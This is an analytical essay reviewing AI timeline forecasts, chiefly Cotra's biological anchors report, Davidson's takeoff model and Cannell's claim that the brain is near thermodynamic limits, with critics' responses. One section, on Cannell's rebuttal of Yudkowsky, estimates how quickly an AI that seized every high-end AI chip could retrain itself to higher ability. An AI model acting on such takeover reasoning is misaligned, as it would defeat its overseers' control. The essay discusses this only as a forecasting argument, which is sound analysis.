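Fu also called models a lagging indicator. The best models of late 2025 had been trained on older chips, and companies had yet to make full use of clusters with more than 100,000 of the newest chips, so there was good reason not to judge the newest chips by those models.

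### One or two more years of scaling

Dettmers accepted that larger training runs produce better models, but he argued that steady improvement in any field takes exponentially growing resources. For years, he said, exponential improvement in GPUs had supplied that growth. Once that improvement ended, companies would have to pay for the growth themselves. He predicted that further scaling would become physically infeasible in "maybe one, maybe two more years" and suggested that Google's latest Gemini model might already mark a plateau.

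Progress did not plateau in 2026, as the ARC-AGI-3 scores and METR's time horizons both show, and this was the essay's clearest failure. A defender could answer that each doubling of the time horizon is only one more step, and that each step may require more resources than the last. That would preserve the general rule about resources, but not the suggestion that progress would soon stop being meaningful.

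The deadline for scaling itself hadn't passed. One year was up by December 2026, but two years would run to the end of 2027. SemiAnalysis' *The Datacenter Backlash Goes Bipartisan* (2026) describes the American data-centre construction planned for 2027 as "largely locked in". For 2028, SemiAnalysis thought the biggest single risk was a long freeze on permits in Texas. Such a freeze could slow AI down, but it would be a political limit rather than the physical one Dettmers had predicted.

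His argument also depends on software running out of improvements at about the same time as hardware. He asserted that the transformer, the design behind nearly all leading language models, is "close to physically optimal", and that even a superintelligence couldn't improve it much. His own work gives some reason to doubt this. In 2024 he took a small open model that solved almost none of the problems on SWE-bench, a test of fixing real software bugs, in large part because it miscopied function names and forgot to close its commands. Correcting for such mistakes raised its score to 24%, close to the 25% that OpenAI's GPT-4o scored at the time, without changing the model's size or its transformer. His December essay also names small Chinese companies that had reached the frontier with modest resources.

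Dettmers sees AI as useful, and in January 2026 he wrote that AI agents should produce more than 90% of code and text. He also said that an AI model had generated over 95% of *Why AGI Will Not Happen*, mostly from his spoken remarks.

### AGI that can do physical work

In the December essay, Dettmers also used a more demanding definition of AGI than most. He argued that a system able to do everything people do must also do physical work, which he described as the largest part of the economy. He expected robots to have limited effects because training data from the physical world is too expensive to collect. Factories already have specialised machines, and he thought the remaining problems, such as sewing sleeves onto T-shirts, were mostly not worth solving.

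Those two claims are in tension. If physical work matters because it is a large part of the economy, it is odd to dismiss the jobs robots still can't do as economically unimportant. Dettmers had also not required physical work in his comment five years earlier, where AGI only had to respond to problems as a competent person would.

The definition is legitimate nonetheless, and no machine had met it by December 2026. But a robot's inability to sew on a sleeve is weak evidence about whether a computer can reason as well as a person, which Dettmers's 2015 brain estimate was supposed to show that computers could not do.

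## Cotra's biological anchors report

Dettmers estimated how much computing it takes to run a brain. In *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, Ajeya Cotra (2020) used the same kind of estimate to work out how much it would take to train a machine that could match one. She asked when somebody could afford to train transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. She pictured the economy growing at about 30% a year instead of 3%.

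Although the report was a draft and Cotra asked readers not to share its graphs on social media, it became the standard forecast. Holden Karnofsky, who then led Open Philanthropy, wrote in Cold Takes' *Forecasting Transformative AI* that it was the forecast he found most informative.

Cotra estimated how much compute it would take to train transformative AI with 2020 methods, then projected how much the largest training run could use in each later year. The forecast date is the year when the compute available passes the compute needed. Epoch AI's *Grokking Bioanchors* describes this as treating compute as a key bottleneck, so that a measurable quantity can be used to forecast when AI will arrive.

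### From running a brain to training one

Cotra began with Carlsmith's central estimate of the brain's computation, 10^15 FLOP/s, from a range of 10^13 to 10^17. She raised it tenfold, to 10^16, because she expected the neural networks of 2020 to be somewhat less efficient than brains. The new figure is the number of FLOP per "subjective second", the amount of work a human does in one second, however fast the hardware runs.

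Cotra next used the estimate of computing speed to estimate the number of parameters. Each parameter in a typical network took part in 1 to 100 operations per input, and Cotra thought that a system working at human speed would process 0.1 to 10 inputs per second. These ranges allow 10^13 to 10^17 parameters. She settled on about 3 × 10^14, which is roughly 1,700 times the number in GPT-3 and slightly below the number of synapses in the brain.

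Training the network then takes

FLOP = F × H × KP^0.8

where F is the FLOP per subjective second, P is the number of parameters, and KP^0.8 is the number of examples the network has to learn from. The exponent of 0.8 came largely from experiments with language models, in which bigger networks needed more data, though not quite in proportion to their size. H is the horizon length, which is how much experience the system must process before it learns whether it did well.

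A language model has a horizon of about one second, because training checks the model's prediction after every token. For a system learning to run a company, it might take a year to see whether a decision was good, so each example would take about 30 million times as much computing. Cotra called horizon length her biggest source of uncertainty.

Cotra's argument for long horizons began with how slowly neural networks learn. GPT-3 had trained on about 3,000 years' worth of reading, yet it was much less useful than a person in almost every job that involves language. Cotra thought that a single model could transform the economy only if it learned new skills about as efficiently as people do. She doubted that researchers could write such a learning method by hand, so training would have to produce it, as evolution did. Evolution tested each animal over a lifetime of months or years, and the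 horizon for learning how to learn might be just as long.

Cotra also saw ways to shorten it. People can reward a step that they expect to be useful much later, as adults do when they praise children for doing homework. Skills learned on short tasks might also carry over to longer ones.

One of Cotra's examples was a system that learns an unfamiliar video game as quickly as a person. She assumed an hour of play per example, 3 × 10^9 parameters, 10^11 FLOP per subjective second, and a value of 1,700 for K:

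10^11 × 3,600 × 1,700 × (3 × 10^9)^0.8 ≈ 2 × 10^25 FLOP

At 10^17 FLOP per dollar, this comes to $200 million, so she wasn't surprised that nobody had done it. (The report prints 10^11 in the last bracket too, but only 3 × 10^9 gives her answer.)

### The six anchors

Cotra used six comparisons with biology, which she called anchors, because she didn't trust any single one. She gave each anchor a probability of being the right one.

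| Anchor | Basis | Median training FLOP | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | Computing done by one brain up to age 32, times 1,000 | 10^28 | 5% |
| Short horizon | Brain-sized network, horizon of about 32 seconds | 10^31 | 20% |
| Genome | As many parameters as the genome has bytes, horizon of about 5 years | 3 × 10^33 | 10% |
| Medium horizon | Brain-sized network, horizon of about 9 hours | 3 × 10^34 | 30% |
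| Long horizon | Brain-sized network, horizon of about 1 year | 10^38 | 15% |
| Evolution | Computing done by all nervous systems since the first animals | 10^41 | 10% |
| None of these | More than any anchor predicts | – | 10% |

The medians for the three horizons come from combining probability distributions, so multiplying the central values doesn't reproduce them exactly. For the short horizon, with K at 1,700, the formula gives 2 × 10^32, about 20 times the published figure. That difference moves the forecast by only two or three years at the growth rates Cotra assumed.

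The lifetime anchor is the simplest. A brain running at 10^15 FLOP/s for 10^9 seconds performs 10^24 FLOP. Cotra multiplied this by 1,000, partly because neural networks were learning from far more data than people do and partly because babies may be born with useful knowledge from evolution. This gave 10^27 FLOP, which a later correction raised to 10^28.

The genome anchor assumes a long horizon but a far smaller network, with 750 million parameters, one for each byte of the human genome. Its rationale is that evolution searched through compact genomes that grow into large brains, rather than through every possible brain. Cotra doubted that researchers could soon design anything so compact. She noted that a mouse's genome is about as big as a person's. By this reasoning, a system that quickly learns new video games should have cost two or three million dollars to train, but nobody had managed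 it.

For the evolution anchor, Cotra took about 10^16 seconds since the first animals with neurons, and assumed that the typical ancestor was something like a nematode, a tiny worm. With 10^21 of these alive at a time, each performing 10^4 FLOP/s,

10^16 × 10^21 × 10^4 = 10^41 FLOP

Scott Alexander's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, on his blog Astral Codex Ten, gives this anchor as 10^45, but Cotra's figure is 10^41. Even an error of four orders of magnitude would barely move her median date, because the anchor has a weight of only 10% and is already far above the middle of the distribution.

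Cotra's correction raised the lifetime anchor by ruling out training runs that companies could already afford. DeepMind's StarCraft program AlphaStar had used about 10^23 FLOP, at a cost of about $1 million. Cotra reasoned that if that much computation, or even a few hundred times more, were enough for transformative AI, some company would probably have paid for it already. She assigned zero probability to requirements below 10^23 FLOP and reduced the probability of those up to 10^27. This removed about 30% of the lifetime anchor's probability and 10% of the short horizon anchor's.

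### When the computing becomes affordable

On the supply side, Cotra estimated that a dollar bought 10^17 FLOP in 2020 and expected that figure to double every 2.5 years. She expected better algorithms to halve the computing needed at about the same pace. She forecast that spending on the largest training run would reach about $1 billion by 2025 and eventually level off at around 1% of American GDP.

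A rough calculation shows how these fit together. The middle of the combined distribution is close to the medium-horizon anchor, at around 10^35 FLOP, about twelve orders of magnitude more than GPT-3 used. At Cotra's price for computing, training GPT-3 cost $3 million. Thirty years allows twelve doublings, so by 2050 a dollar buys 4,096 times as much computing, and each operation achieves 4,096 times as much. Together these gains give a factor of about 17 million. The remaining factor of 60,000 has to come from spending, which means a single training run costing about $180 billion.

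Cotra's full model produced almost the same date. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors*, the median was 2052, with about a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031 and nearly an 80% chance by 2100. The 2100 figure is below 100% partly because Cotra assumed that if none of the anchors was high enough, transformative AI would not arrive this century.

### Cotra's revisions

By August 2022, Cotra had moved her median forecast for transformative AI from 2050 to 2040 (Stein-Perlman, 2022, *Ajeya's TAI timeline shortened from 2050 to 2040*). She also raised her probability of transformative AI by 2036 from 15% to 35%.

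The main reason was that Cotra lowered the bar for the system she was forecasting. In 2020 she had imagined one that could do almost everything a remote worker can. In *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*, Cotra (2022) argued that AI able to do most machine-learning research would be enough, because it would soon produce AI that could do the rest. Such a system might not need to learn new skills efficiently, which made short horizons more plausible. She also found that a dollar bought nearly ten times as much computing in 2020 as she had estimated.

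A discovery about language models moved Cotra's estimate in the other direction. In 2022 DeepMind researchers found that, for the best use of a given amount of computing, training data should grow in proportion to the size of the network, not to the 0.8 power of its size. Applying this finding meant that training a model to a given standard took less computing. But Cotra had fixed her network at roughly the size of a brain, so her formula required more data, which raised its estimate of the computing needed for transformative AI. Commenters objected that a more efficient way to train models is hardly a reason to expect AI later. This is a good objection, and it applies to all three anchors that use a brain-sized network.

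Cotra also cited the lack of successful products based on language models as a reason for a later date, four months before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

Cotra acknowledged social pressures on her forecast. A big change to it would make her earlier views look less reasonable, which gave her a reason to revise it slowly. But most of her friends expected AI soon and often criticised her for expecting it later.

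Her more recent forecasts are about particular milestones and don't give a new median year. In January 2026, on the blog Planned Obsolescence, she gave a 10% chance that AI would almost fully automate AI research by the end of the year, and a 5% chance of a system better than the leading human expert in every field. She expected the longest METR time horizon to reach 24 hours by then. In a March post on the same blog, *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026), she already considered her software forecasts much too conservative. METR's November figure of 27 hours is close to her original number, although it comes from a new and harder set of tasks. In another post there in August, *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), she estimated that AI was reaching her milestones 30–50% faster than she had expected.

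### Davidson's model and Crox's update

Tom Davidson, a colleague of Cotra's at Open Philanthropy, extended her model in 2023 by letting AI affect the trends in hardware, spending and algorithms, which Cotra had treated as fixed. In his model, investors put more money into AI once it can do a useful share of the economy's work, and chips and algorithms improve faster once it can do a share of the research.

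It therefore matters how much effective compute separates AI that can do a little of the work from AI that can do all of it. Effective compute counts better algorithms as if they were extra physical computing. Crox (2025), in *Takeoff speeds update*, gives Davidson's central estimate as two orders of magnitude to go from automating 1% of tasks to 20%, and four more to reach 100%. In Davidson's model, full automation needed 10^36 FLOP with 2022 algorithms. The model reached that point around 2040, according to Crox, while Alexander gives its median as 2043.

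John Crox compared the growth that Davidson had assumed with the growth that Epoch AI had since measured. Alexander published a similar comparison that included Cotra. Their figures differ somewhat, and it takes only a line of arithmetic to see what each implies for a gap of twelve orders of magnitude:

years needed = 12 / log10(yearly growth)

| | Assumed growth | Years needed | Measured growth | Years needed |
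|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alexander, for Cotra and Davidson | 3.6-fold | 22 | 10.7-fold | 12 |
| Crox, for Davidson | 2.5-fold | 30 | 12-fold | 11 |

Starting from 2020, effective compute would grow by twelve orders of magnitude by 2031 or 2032 at the measured rates, and by about 2042 at the assumed rate of 3.6-fold a year. Cotra's actual median is ten years later, in 2052, so 3.6-fold can't be the average rate over her whole forecast. Growth of about 2.4-fold a year, which is close to Crox's figure, would cover the twelve orders of magnitude by 2052.

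Algorithms account for roughly three-quarters of the gap between 3.6 and 10.7, measured on a logarithmic scale. Cotra assumed that they would improve by about 30% a year, but according to Epoch's data they improved about threefold a year. Longer training runs, which Cotra had left out, explain some of the rest. Her assumptions about spending and the price of computing were much closer.

Cotra had warned that this was the weakest part of the model, writing that she had "done very little research into algorithmic progress trends". She relied mainly on one study of image classifiers, in which the computing needed for a fixed result halved every 16 months. She assumed slower progress for transformative AI because it would be a broader and harder target.

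### Was it one bad parameter?

Alexander concludes that the method was sound and that one badly estimated parameter ruined the result. He credits Cotra with expecting AI to improve smoothly as computing grew, which many critics had doubted. He argues that her model would have made a startling and accurate forecast in 2020 if it had used the right growth rates.

Part of his evidence is that Davidson's model predicts full automation in 2030 when Crox uses Epoch's numbers. But according to Crox, Epoch's growth rates alone only moved the date from 2040 to late 2034. To get to 2030, Crox also had to lower the computing required from 10^36 FLOP to 2 × 10^32, a factor of 5,000.

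Crox got the lower requirement by starting from existing AI instead of the brain. He estimated that the best systems of late 2024 had used about 10^27 effective FLOP and could do about 2.5% of AI researchers' tasks, then applied Davidson's gap between partial and full automation. With this change alone, the model gave 2032, and with both changes it gave late 2028. After he allowed for slower growth in later years, his average was 2030. The 2.5% is a guess, which Crox admits is "hard to ground empirically". His most aggressive scenario starts from 10% and has AI doing every task by the end of 2026, which was clearly not going to happen with a few weeks of the year left.

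The size of the models also suggests that Cotra's requirement was too high. In August 2026 she estimated that a leading model used perhaps 4 × 10^11 FLOP per token. At human reading speed, this is about 2 × 10^12 FLOP per second, 5,000 times less than the 10^16 in her formula. One such model, Anthropic's Fable, had finished the video game Pokémon FireRed in about 50 hours, which Cotra thought was close to the time a typical ten-year-old would need. This differs slightly from the test she described in 2020, because people have written about Pokémon at length. But every tenfold reduction in network size cuts the training requirement about 63-fold, so if models anywhere near this size can transform the economy, her brain-sized anchors are far too high.

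How accurate Cotra's compute requirement was depends on when transformative AI arrives. If effective compute grew 10.7-fold every year after GPT-3, the largest training runs of late 2026 used the equivalent of about 10^30 FLOP with 2020 algorithms. That is well past the lifetime anchor and about a tenth of the short-horizon anchor. If transformative AI arrives around 2032, the middle of Cotra's distribution was about right, and Alexander's diagnosis is correct. If it arrives by the end of 2027, the date by which Legg expects his less demanding "Minimal AGI", it will have taken about 2 × 10^31 FLOP by the same measure. Cotra's central estimate of the requirement would then have been several thousand times too high, in addition to the error about algorithms.

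Another difficulty, raised by a commenter on Astral Codex Ten, is that when Cotra moved her forecast date earlier in 2022, she gave about five reasons, and none was simply a faster rate of algorithmic progress. She could have changed that number, because a commenter on her 2022 post had asked about newer data that suggested a doubling every year. The forecast got closer to the truth mainly because she changed her mind about what AI would need to do and how it would learn.

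### Averaging guesses

A reply to Alexander on LessWrong rejects the method itself. People often estimate an unknown quantity by multiplying several rough guesses, and this works surprisingly well because the errors partly cancel. If five guesses are each off by a factor of two in a random direction, their product is typically off by a factor of less than five. But the guesses have to be roughly right to begin with. According to the reply, nobody knew enough about intelligence to make such guesses about the computing it requires, and averaging six guesses only hid that ignorance. Yudkowsky had made a similar objection in 2021.

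The reply's main example is the nematodes. It's hard to see why the nervous systems of 10^21 worms should have any bearing on how much compute it takes to train an AI. Alexander answers that the very high and very low anchors cancel out, so dropping all but the medium-horizon anchor hardly changes the predicted date. The reply counters that if a method produces absurd numbers at the extremes, people should be suspicious of the number in the middle too.

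The reply seems too harsh on the evolution anchor, which Cotra used mostly as an upper limit. A search that copies evolution would waste computation on creatures that don't lead to intelligence, and the worms are a fair proxy for that waste. The reply's criticism of the middle of the distribution is stronger. Cotra gave the medium horizon the largest weight because she thought her reasons for shortening the horizon might reduce it from months to hours, but she acknowledged that she had no measurement to support this.

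The economist David Roodman had noticed a related problem before the report came out. His main criticism, quoted in *Roodman's thoughts on biological anchors*, was of its "ecumenical" approach. Cotra treated the anchors as rival theories, one of which is right, so her combined distribution spans all of them. If the anchors were instead noisy measurements of the same quantity, the usual method of combining them would give more weight to the more precise ones, and the result would be narrower than any of them. The anchors don't fit either description well, because four of them use the same estimate of the brain's computing power and the same rule for how much data a network needs.

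The choice of horizon matters more than Alexander suggests. The short and long horizons are seven orders of magnitude apart, which is about 13 years of growth at 3.6-fold a year and nearly 7 years even at 10.7-fold. Alexander plays down the choice because the model has to cross twelve orders of magnitude anyway.

He also argues that METR's results rule out the short horizon, since models can already do tasks that take people seconds or minutes but haven't transformed the economy. This confuses the length of the tasks a finished model can complete, which METR measures, with Cotra's horizon, which is how long a system must wait for feedback during training. A model trained mostly to predict the next token, with a horizon of about a second, can go on to complete a task that takes a person hours. If anything, the success of such models is evidence that training with short horizons can produce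 strong capabilities. But companies now also train models on long tasks with feedback only at the end, so a modern model's effective horizon is hard to state.

### Thinking longer before answering

Since late 2024 the leading models have been reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. They use more computing for each answer, known as test-time compute, which Cotra's model did not account for. The LessWrong reply argues that a forecast based on training compute was bound to miss this kind of change. Progress had sped up even though GPT-5 probably used less than ten times as much training compute as GPT-4, compared with a roughly hundredfold increase between earlier generations.

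Epoch AI has data that support the reply. Its Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many benchmarks into one score, has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models, compared with 6 points a year for non-reasoning models. Alexander accepts that the trend broke, but doubts that the break was large enough to matter across twelve orders of magnitude. Other commenters on LessWrong thought that extra thinking would soon cost more than hiring a person, which would limit how much of it companies can use.

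Neither side has quite proved its case. A one-off gain wouldn't matter much over thirty years, as Alexander says, but it matters a good deal if the whole remaining gap takes only a few years to close. And a jump in benchmark scores doesn't show that training compute stopped being important, because reasoning models are still built on large networks.

Forecasters have since kept more of Cotra's supply side than of her anchors. According to the same reply, Daniel Kokotajlo praised her model but replaced the anchors with his own estimates of the computing required. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that he expected an automated coder by mid-2028, meaning a system so useful that an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. This is a much lower bar than transformative AI.

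### An upper bound that depends on growth

Karnofsky had defended the report on more modest grounds in 2021. In the Cold Takes post *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, he agreed with most of the specific criticisms he had heard but still thought the report was useful as a soft upper bound on AI timelines. If even an extravagant training method becomes affordable by a certain date, AI probably won't take much longer, and somebody may well find a cheaper method first. On this reading, AI arriving in 2030 doesn't count against the report.

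This defence of the 2052 median is fair, but it doesn't cover the early part of the forecast. Cotra gave a probability for every year, including a chance of only about 10% by 2031. Alexander points out that by early 2026 many forecasters put their medians around that date. Marius Hobbhahn of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research had criticised the model for this kind of overconfidence about four years earlier. The model used fixed values for the price of computing and the speed of algorithmic progress, so the forecast didn't reflect uncertainty about either.

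The blogger nostalgebraist thought the model was simpler than it looked and Cotra had spent her time on the wrong parts of it. He argued that it mostly restated the assumption that Moore's law would continue. If computing keeps getting cheaper indefinitely, any requirement eventually becomes affordable, including a rerun of evolution. He mentioned the thin evidence for algorithmic progress only in passing, though that turned out to be the more serious weakness. In the rough calculation for 2050, cheaper chips account for less than a third of the twelve orders of magnitude, so the median didn't depend on Moore's law alone.

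His criticism applies better to Karnofsky's upper bound, which holds only if growth lasts long enough to reach the anchors that require the most compute. If effective compute grew 10.7-fold a year, it would reach even the evolution anchor around 2037. But physical compute would have to keep growing 3.6-fold a year until a single training run used about 10^33 FLOP. Crox expects energy supply to become a serious obstacle at about 10^29 FLOP, and delays in moving data around a data centre at about 10^31. Training runs growing 3.6-fold a year would reach 10^29 FLOP by about 2030.

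## Cannell's argument that the brain is near the physical limit of efficiency

Jacob Cannell, an AI researcher with a background in graphics programming, considered how far machines could surpass people after matching them in a 2022 essay on LessWrong. He argued that the brain already computes about as efficiently as any conventional machine of its size and power could.

If the brain uses a million times more energy than physics requires, chips could still become a million times more efficient after matching it. Cannell thought this would take perhaps two decades at the usual pace, but machines that helped design their own chips might get there much sooner. If the brain is close to the limit, most of the possible improvement will already have happened by the time a machine matches it, so a sudden leap is less likely.

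### An energy budget for the brain

At body temperature the Landauer limit is about 0.0185 electronvolts (eV) per bit, where one eV is 1.6 × 10^-19 joules. Cannell argued that no practical machine can get by on so little, because random heat would keep flipping its bits. In his model, the chance of an error is

e^(-E/kT)

where E is the energy that holds the bit in place. At room temperature, a bit held by 0.1 eV goes wrong about 2% of the time, and one held by 1 eV about once in 6 × 10^16 operations. Cannell therefore took about 1 eV as the price of a reliable bit, more than 50 times the Landauer limit. (A chip that switches 10^19 times per second would still make over a hundred errors per second at 1 eV, where Cannell calculated two per month. Getting down to two per month takes only 1.5 eV, so the slip hardly matters.)

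In Cannell's account, a synapse multiplies the incoming signal by the strength of the connection, representing these quantities by numbers of ions. The number of ions varies randomly, so each extra bit of precision requires four times as many. Eight bits require 2^16 ions, which he rounded up to 100,000. At 0.1 eV per ion, one multiplication uses 10^4 eV, or 1.6 × 10^-15 joules. He estimated that the brain performs 10^14 to 10^15 multiplications per second, which would use 0.16 to 1.6 watts.

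Signals also have to travel. Cannell modelled a wire as a row of tiles about a nanometre long, each of which passes the bit to the next and loses about 10^-19 joules. The brain has roughly a million kilometres of fibres, or 10^18 nanometres. At 10 bits per second, this gives

10^18 × 10 × 10^-19 = 1 watt

The total minimum is 1 to 3 watts. Cannell put the brain's actual consumption at 10 watts, half the usual figure, and concluded that the brain is within about a factor of ten of the limit. But his wire estimate looks generous. He also assumed that a typical synapse receives a signal only once every two seconds, so each signal would have to carry 20 bits. If each signal carries fewer bits, the minimum is lower and the brain looks less efficient.

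Cannell explained the brain's slowness in the same way. Neurons fire at most about 1,000 times per second, a million times slower than a chip's clock. Running the same circuits a million times faster would take about 10 megawatts.

### Why Cannell doubted a sudden leap

Yudkowsky had long warned that an AI might improve itself from human level to far above it within days or hours. Cannell (2023) argued against this scenario in *Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom* and gave the hardware argument in more detail in *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2* (2023). He thought such a leap was possible but unlikely. New chips take months or years to design and manufacture. Yudkowsky expected molecular machines to get around this delay, but Cannell argued that living cells are already molecular machines and run close to the thermodynamic limit.

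The remaining possibility is that an AI improves by taking over existing chips. Cannell estimated that a human-level AI would take 10^24 to 10^26 FLOP to train, and that all the high-end AI chips in the world, fewer than a million in 2023, could do about 10^26 FLOP per day. If each further level of ability takes ten times as much training, an AI that had needed 10^26 FLOP and then seized every chip would take ten days to get one level higher. One that had needed only 10^24 could climb two levels in little more than a day. Cannell acknowledged that faster chips would weaken this bound, and companies have since installed many of them.

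His training estimate is essentially Cotra's lifetime anchor without the thousandfold allowance, and it comes out two to four orders of magnitude lower.

### Where "half a million" comes from

Yudkowsky had claimed in 2021 that the brain's computation is about half a million times less efficient than the thermodynamic limit. His reason was that a nerve cell has to pump thousands of ions in and out of each stretch of fibre before it can send another signal. He didn't show a calculation, but Cannell's own figures for a synapse reproduce the number:

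100,000 ions × 0.1 eV = 10^4 eV

10^4 eV / 0.0185 eV per bit ≈ 540,000

If all those ions convey a single bit, the synapse uses half a million times the minimum energy. Cannell instead compares the same 10^4 eV with the energy needed for an 8-bit multiplication done with ions, and finds no waste. The two men could agree about the ions and still disagree about efficiency, because they measure it against different baselines.

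Yudkowsky objected in the comments on *$250 prize for checking Jake Cannell's Brain Efficiency* (2023), which announced a contest to find errors in the essay. He asked why a rough multiplication should need 100,000 ions. Cannell answered that a synapse also has to store its strength and adjust it during learning, and that artificial networks need about 8 bits for this.

That is a reason to want the precision, but not a reason to get it by counting ions. The pseudonymous LessWrong writer DaemonicSigil made this point in *The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation* (2023). A digital circuit can multiply two 8-bit numbers by erasing at most 16 bits, which takes about 0.3 eV at the Landauer limit. Counting ions uses about 30,000 times as much energy.

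An even lower count of the brain's useful work appears in *Thermodynamic Bound on Energy and Negentropy Costs of Inference* (2025). It includes only the changes in whether each neuron is active, on the grounds that much of the remaining computation could in principle be reversible. With 10^11 neurons changing 10 times per second, that is 10^12 bits per second. The size of the brain's inefficiency therefore depends on the count:

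| What counts as the brain's useful work | Rate per second | Energy used, relative to the minimum |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons switching on or off | 10^12 bits | 7 billion times |
| One bit for each signal at a synapse | 10^14 bits | 70 million times |
| 10^15 FLOP/s, with 16 bits erased per FLOP | 1.6 × 10^16 bits | 420,000 times |
| Cannell's reliable multiplications and wires | 10^14 to 10^15 operations | 4 to 9 times |

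The top three rows use 20 watts and the bare Landauer limit, while the last uses Cannell's 10 watts and his higher minimum. Yudkowsky's figure matches the third row well, though there is no evidence that he calculated it that way.

At 10 watts and 10^14 operations per second, the brain uses about 600,000 eV per operation. A millionfold improvement would leave less than 1 eV, which by Cannell's standard is too little for even one reliable bit. If Yudkowsky meant that somebody could build such a machine without making it larger or slower, Cannell thought he was wrong. If he meant an exotic machine that avoids erasing bits, Cannell agreed, but thought the point had little bearing on a sudden leap.

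Two physicists whom Open Philanthropy consulted for Joseph Carlsmith's brain report were closer to Yudkowsky on the thermodynamics. Jess Riedel thought it very unlikely that the brain's computation is near the Landauer limit (*Discussions with Dr. Jess Riedel*, Open Philanthropy, 2020). David Wolpert expected signalling along nerve fibres to be very far from the limit, although he had found that cells build proteins very efficiently (*A conversation with Professor David Wolpert*, Open Philanthropy, 2020).

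### Does moving a bit cost energy?

Cannell's wire calculation drew the most criticism. Thermodynamics sets a minimum energy for erasing a bit, but not for moving one. DaemonicSigil gives the example of a hard drive drifting through space, which carries its data any distance without using energy. The energy that set it moving can be recovered when it slows down.

Steven Byrnes rejected Cannell's division of a wire into tiles that pass bits along. In remarks quoted in *Brain Efficiency Cannell Prize Contest Award Ceremony* (2023), he describes a wire a tenth of a millimetre long. When the voltage at one end rises over a tenth of a nanosecond, it rises along the whole wire at practically the same time. No tile copies a bit from its neighbour, so the Landauer limit does not apply.

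Another contestant, spxtr, tried the model on a real product, 100 metres of coaxial cable. If one watt of signal goes in, about 0.9 watts turn into heat on the way, and Shannon's formula for a noisy channel allows about 1.6 × 10^11 bits per second. Since 100 metres is 10^5 millimetres,

0.9 / (1.6 × 10^11 × 10^5) ≈ 6 × 10^-17 joules per bit per millimetre

Cannell's supposed minimum was 10^-14, nearly 200 times higher.

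Cannell admitted that he had at first been wrong to treat such cables like the wires on a chip, but maintained that his argument was about wires far too thin to guide a wave. For those wires his number is about right, though engineers usually explain the loss differently. They calculate it from the wire's capacitance C and the voltage V, as ½CV² for each change of voltage. *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) gives a typical capacitance of 2 picofarads per centimetre. At 1 volt, this works out to 10^-13 joules per millimetre, which is Cannell's figure for that voltage.

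The two models give different results at lower voltages. Cannell has the loss fall in proportion to the voltage, but it falls with the square of the voltage. At 0.1 volts, the capacitance formula gives 10^-15 joules per millimetre, a tenth of his minimum. Thermal noise wouldn't obscure such a signal, since it is only about 0.1 millivolts on a millimetre of this wire. Chips run at higher voltages because their transistors require them, which is an engineering problem rather than a physical limit.

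### Erasing a bit reliably

The argument for 1 eV per bit has the same weakness. A bit needs a high energy barrier while the computer is using it, but DaemonicSigil pointed out that the computer can lower the barrier before erasing the bit and recover most of the energy.

In a follow-up post, *Time and energy costs to erase a bit* (2023), DaemonicSigil simulated this with a particle that could sit in any of four places in a row. The two outer places represented 0 and 1, with a barrier between them. The device moved the particle gently to the middle, where the barrier no longer separated the two states, and then pushed it to one side. It used 0.81 kT of energy on average, slightly above the Landauer limit of 0.69 kT, with one error in 10^15 attempts. Landauer's two-sided model used about 20 kT at the same reliability.

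Cannell objected that DaemonicSigil had calculated the average energy per erasure, which is little guide to the energy needed to erase one particular bit reliably. He misread the simulation, in which the energy varied between attempts but the erasure nearly always worked. His better objection was that the model left out the energy used by whatever raises and lowers the barriers.

Cannell relied partly on Mike Frank, a leading researcher on reversible computing, who had written that any reliable irreversible device must lose about 1 eV per operation. Frank then joined the discussion and explained that his figure was for conventional designs, which discard all of a signal's energy, and that more complicated methods can in theory get closer to the Landauer limit. But those methods take more time, and most published treatments leave out the energy needed to control them. Frank wanted to see a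 detailed design for a specific mechanism before drawing conclusions about real machines.

### What each side conceded

In the comments on DaemonicSigil's first post, Cannell accepted that he should at least have written "limits for conventional computation". He had meant machines that discard the energy of each bit, as brains and ordinary chips do. He thought it obvious that a future reversible computer could beat the brain. In the same comments, he forecast mostly smooth but enormous change leading to a singularity around 2048.

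Cannell also conceded part of his argument about size. His essay calculates that a brain ten times smaller in each direction would heat up to about 1,180 kelvin. Critics replied that the formula assumes an object loses heat only by radiation, whereas blood cools brains and fans cool chips. Cannell's own figures show graphics chips giving off about a thousand times as much heat per square metre as the brain. He answered that the temperature argument wasn't one of his core claims.

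Yudkowsky conceded less, but admitted misreading Cannell as claiming that graphics chips were already about as efficient as brains. The contest's organiser, who had once given a talk on Cannell's views, became much more sceptical of them and thought the tile model was probably invalid. The organiser still agreed with much of what Cannell wrote about trade-offs between size, speed and energy. Cannell helped pay the prizes, which went to Byrnes, DaemonicSigil, spxtr and Ege Erdil.

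### Joules per operation

With the thermodynamic claim gone, Cannell's case depends on how good conventional chips can get. Erdil had meanwhile worked on that question with Anson Ho and Tamay Besiroglu, and their estimate makes a useful comparison with current chips and the brain:

| | Joules per operation |
|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 chip, 16-bit | 7 × 10^-13 |
| Nvidia B200 chip, 16-bit | 4 × 10^-13 |
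| Nvidia B200 chip, 4-bit | 1.1 × 10^-13 |
| Brain, at 20 watts and 10^15 FLOP/s | 2 × 10^-14 |
| Floor for conventional chips, 4-bit (Ho and colleagues) | 2 × 10^-16 |
| Erasing 16 bits at the Landauer limit | 5 × 10^-20 |

The chip figures are rated power divided by rated speed, which chips rarely reach in practice. By these figures, the brain is about five times as efficient as a B200 and 35 times as efficient as an H100. But this comparison depends on the estimate of how much computing the brain does. If 10^13 FLOP/s is enough to match the brain, both chips are already more efficient. If it takes 10^17, the brain uses 2 × 10^-16 joules per operation, which is right at the physical limit for conventional chips.

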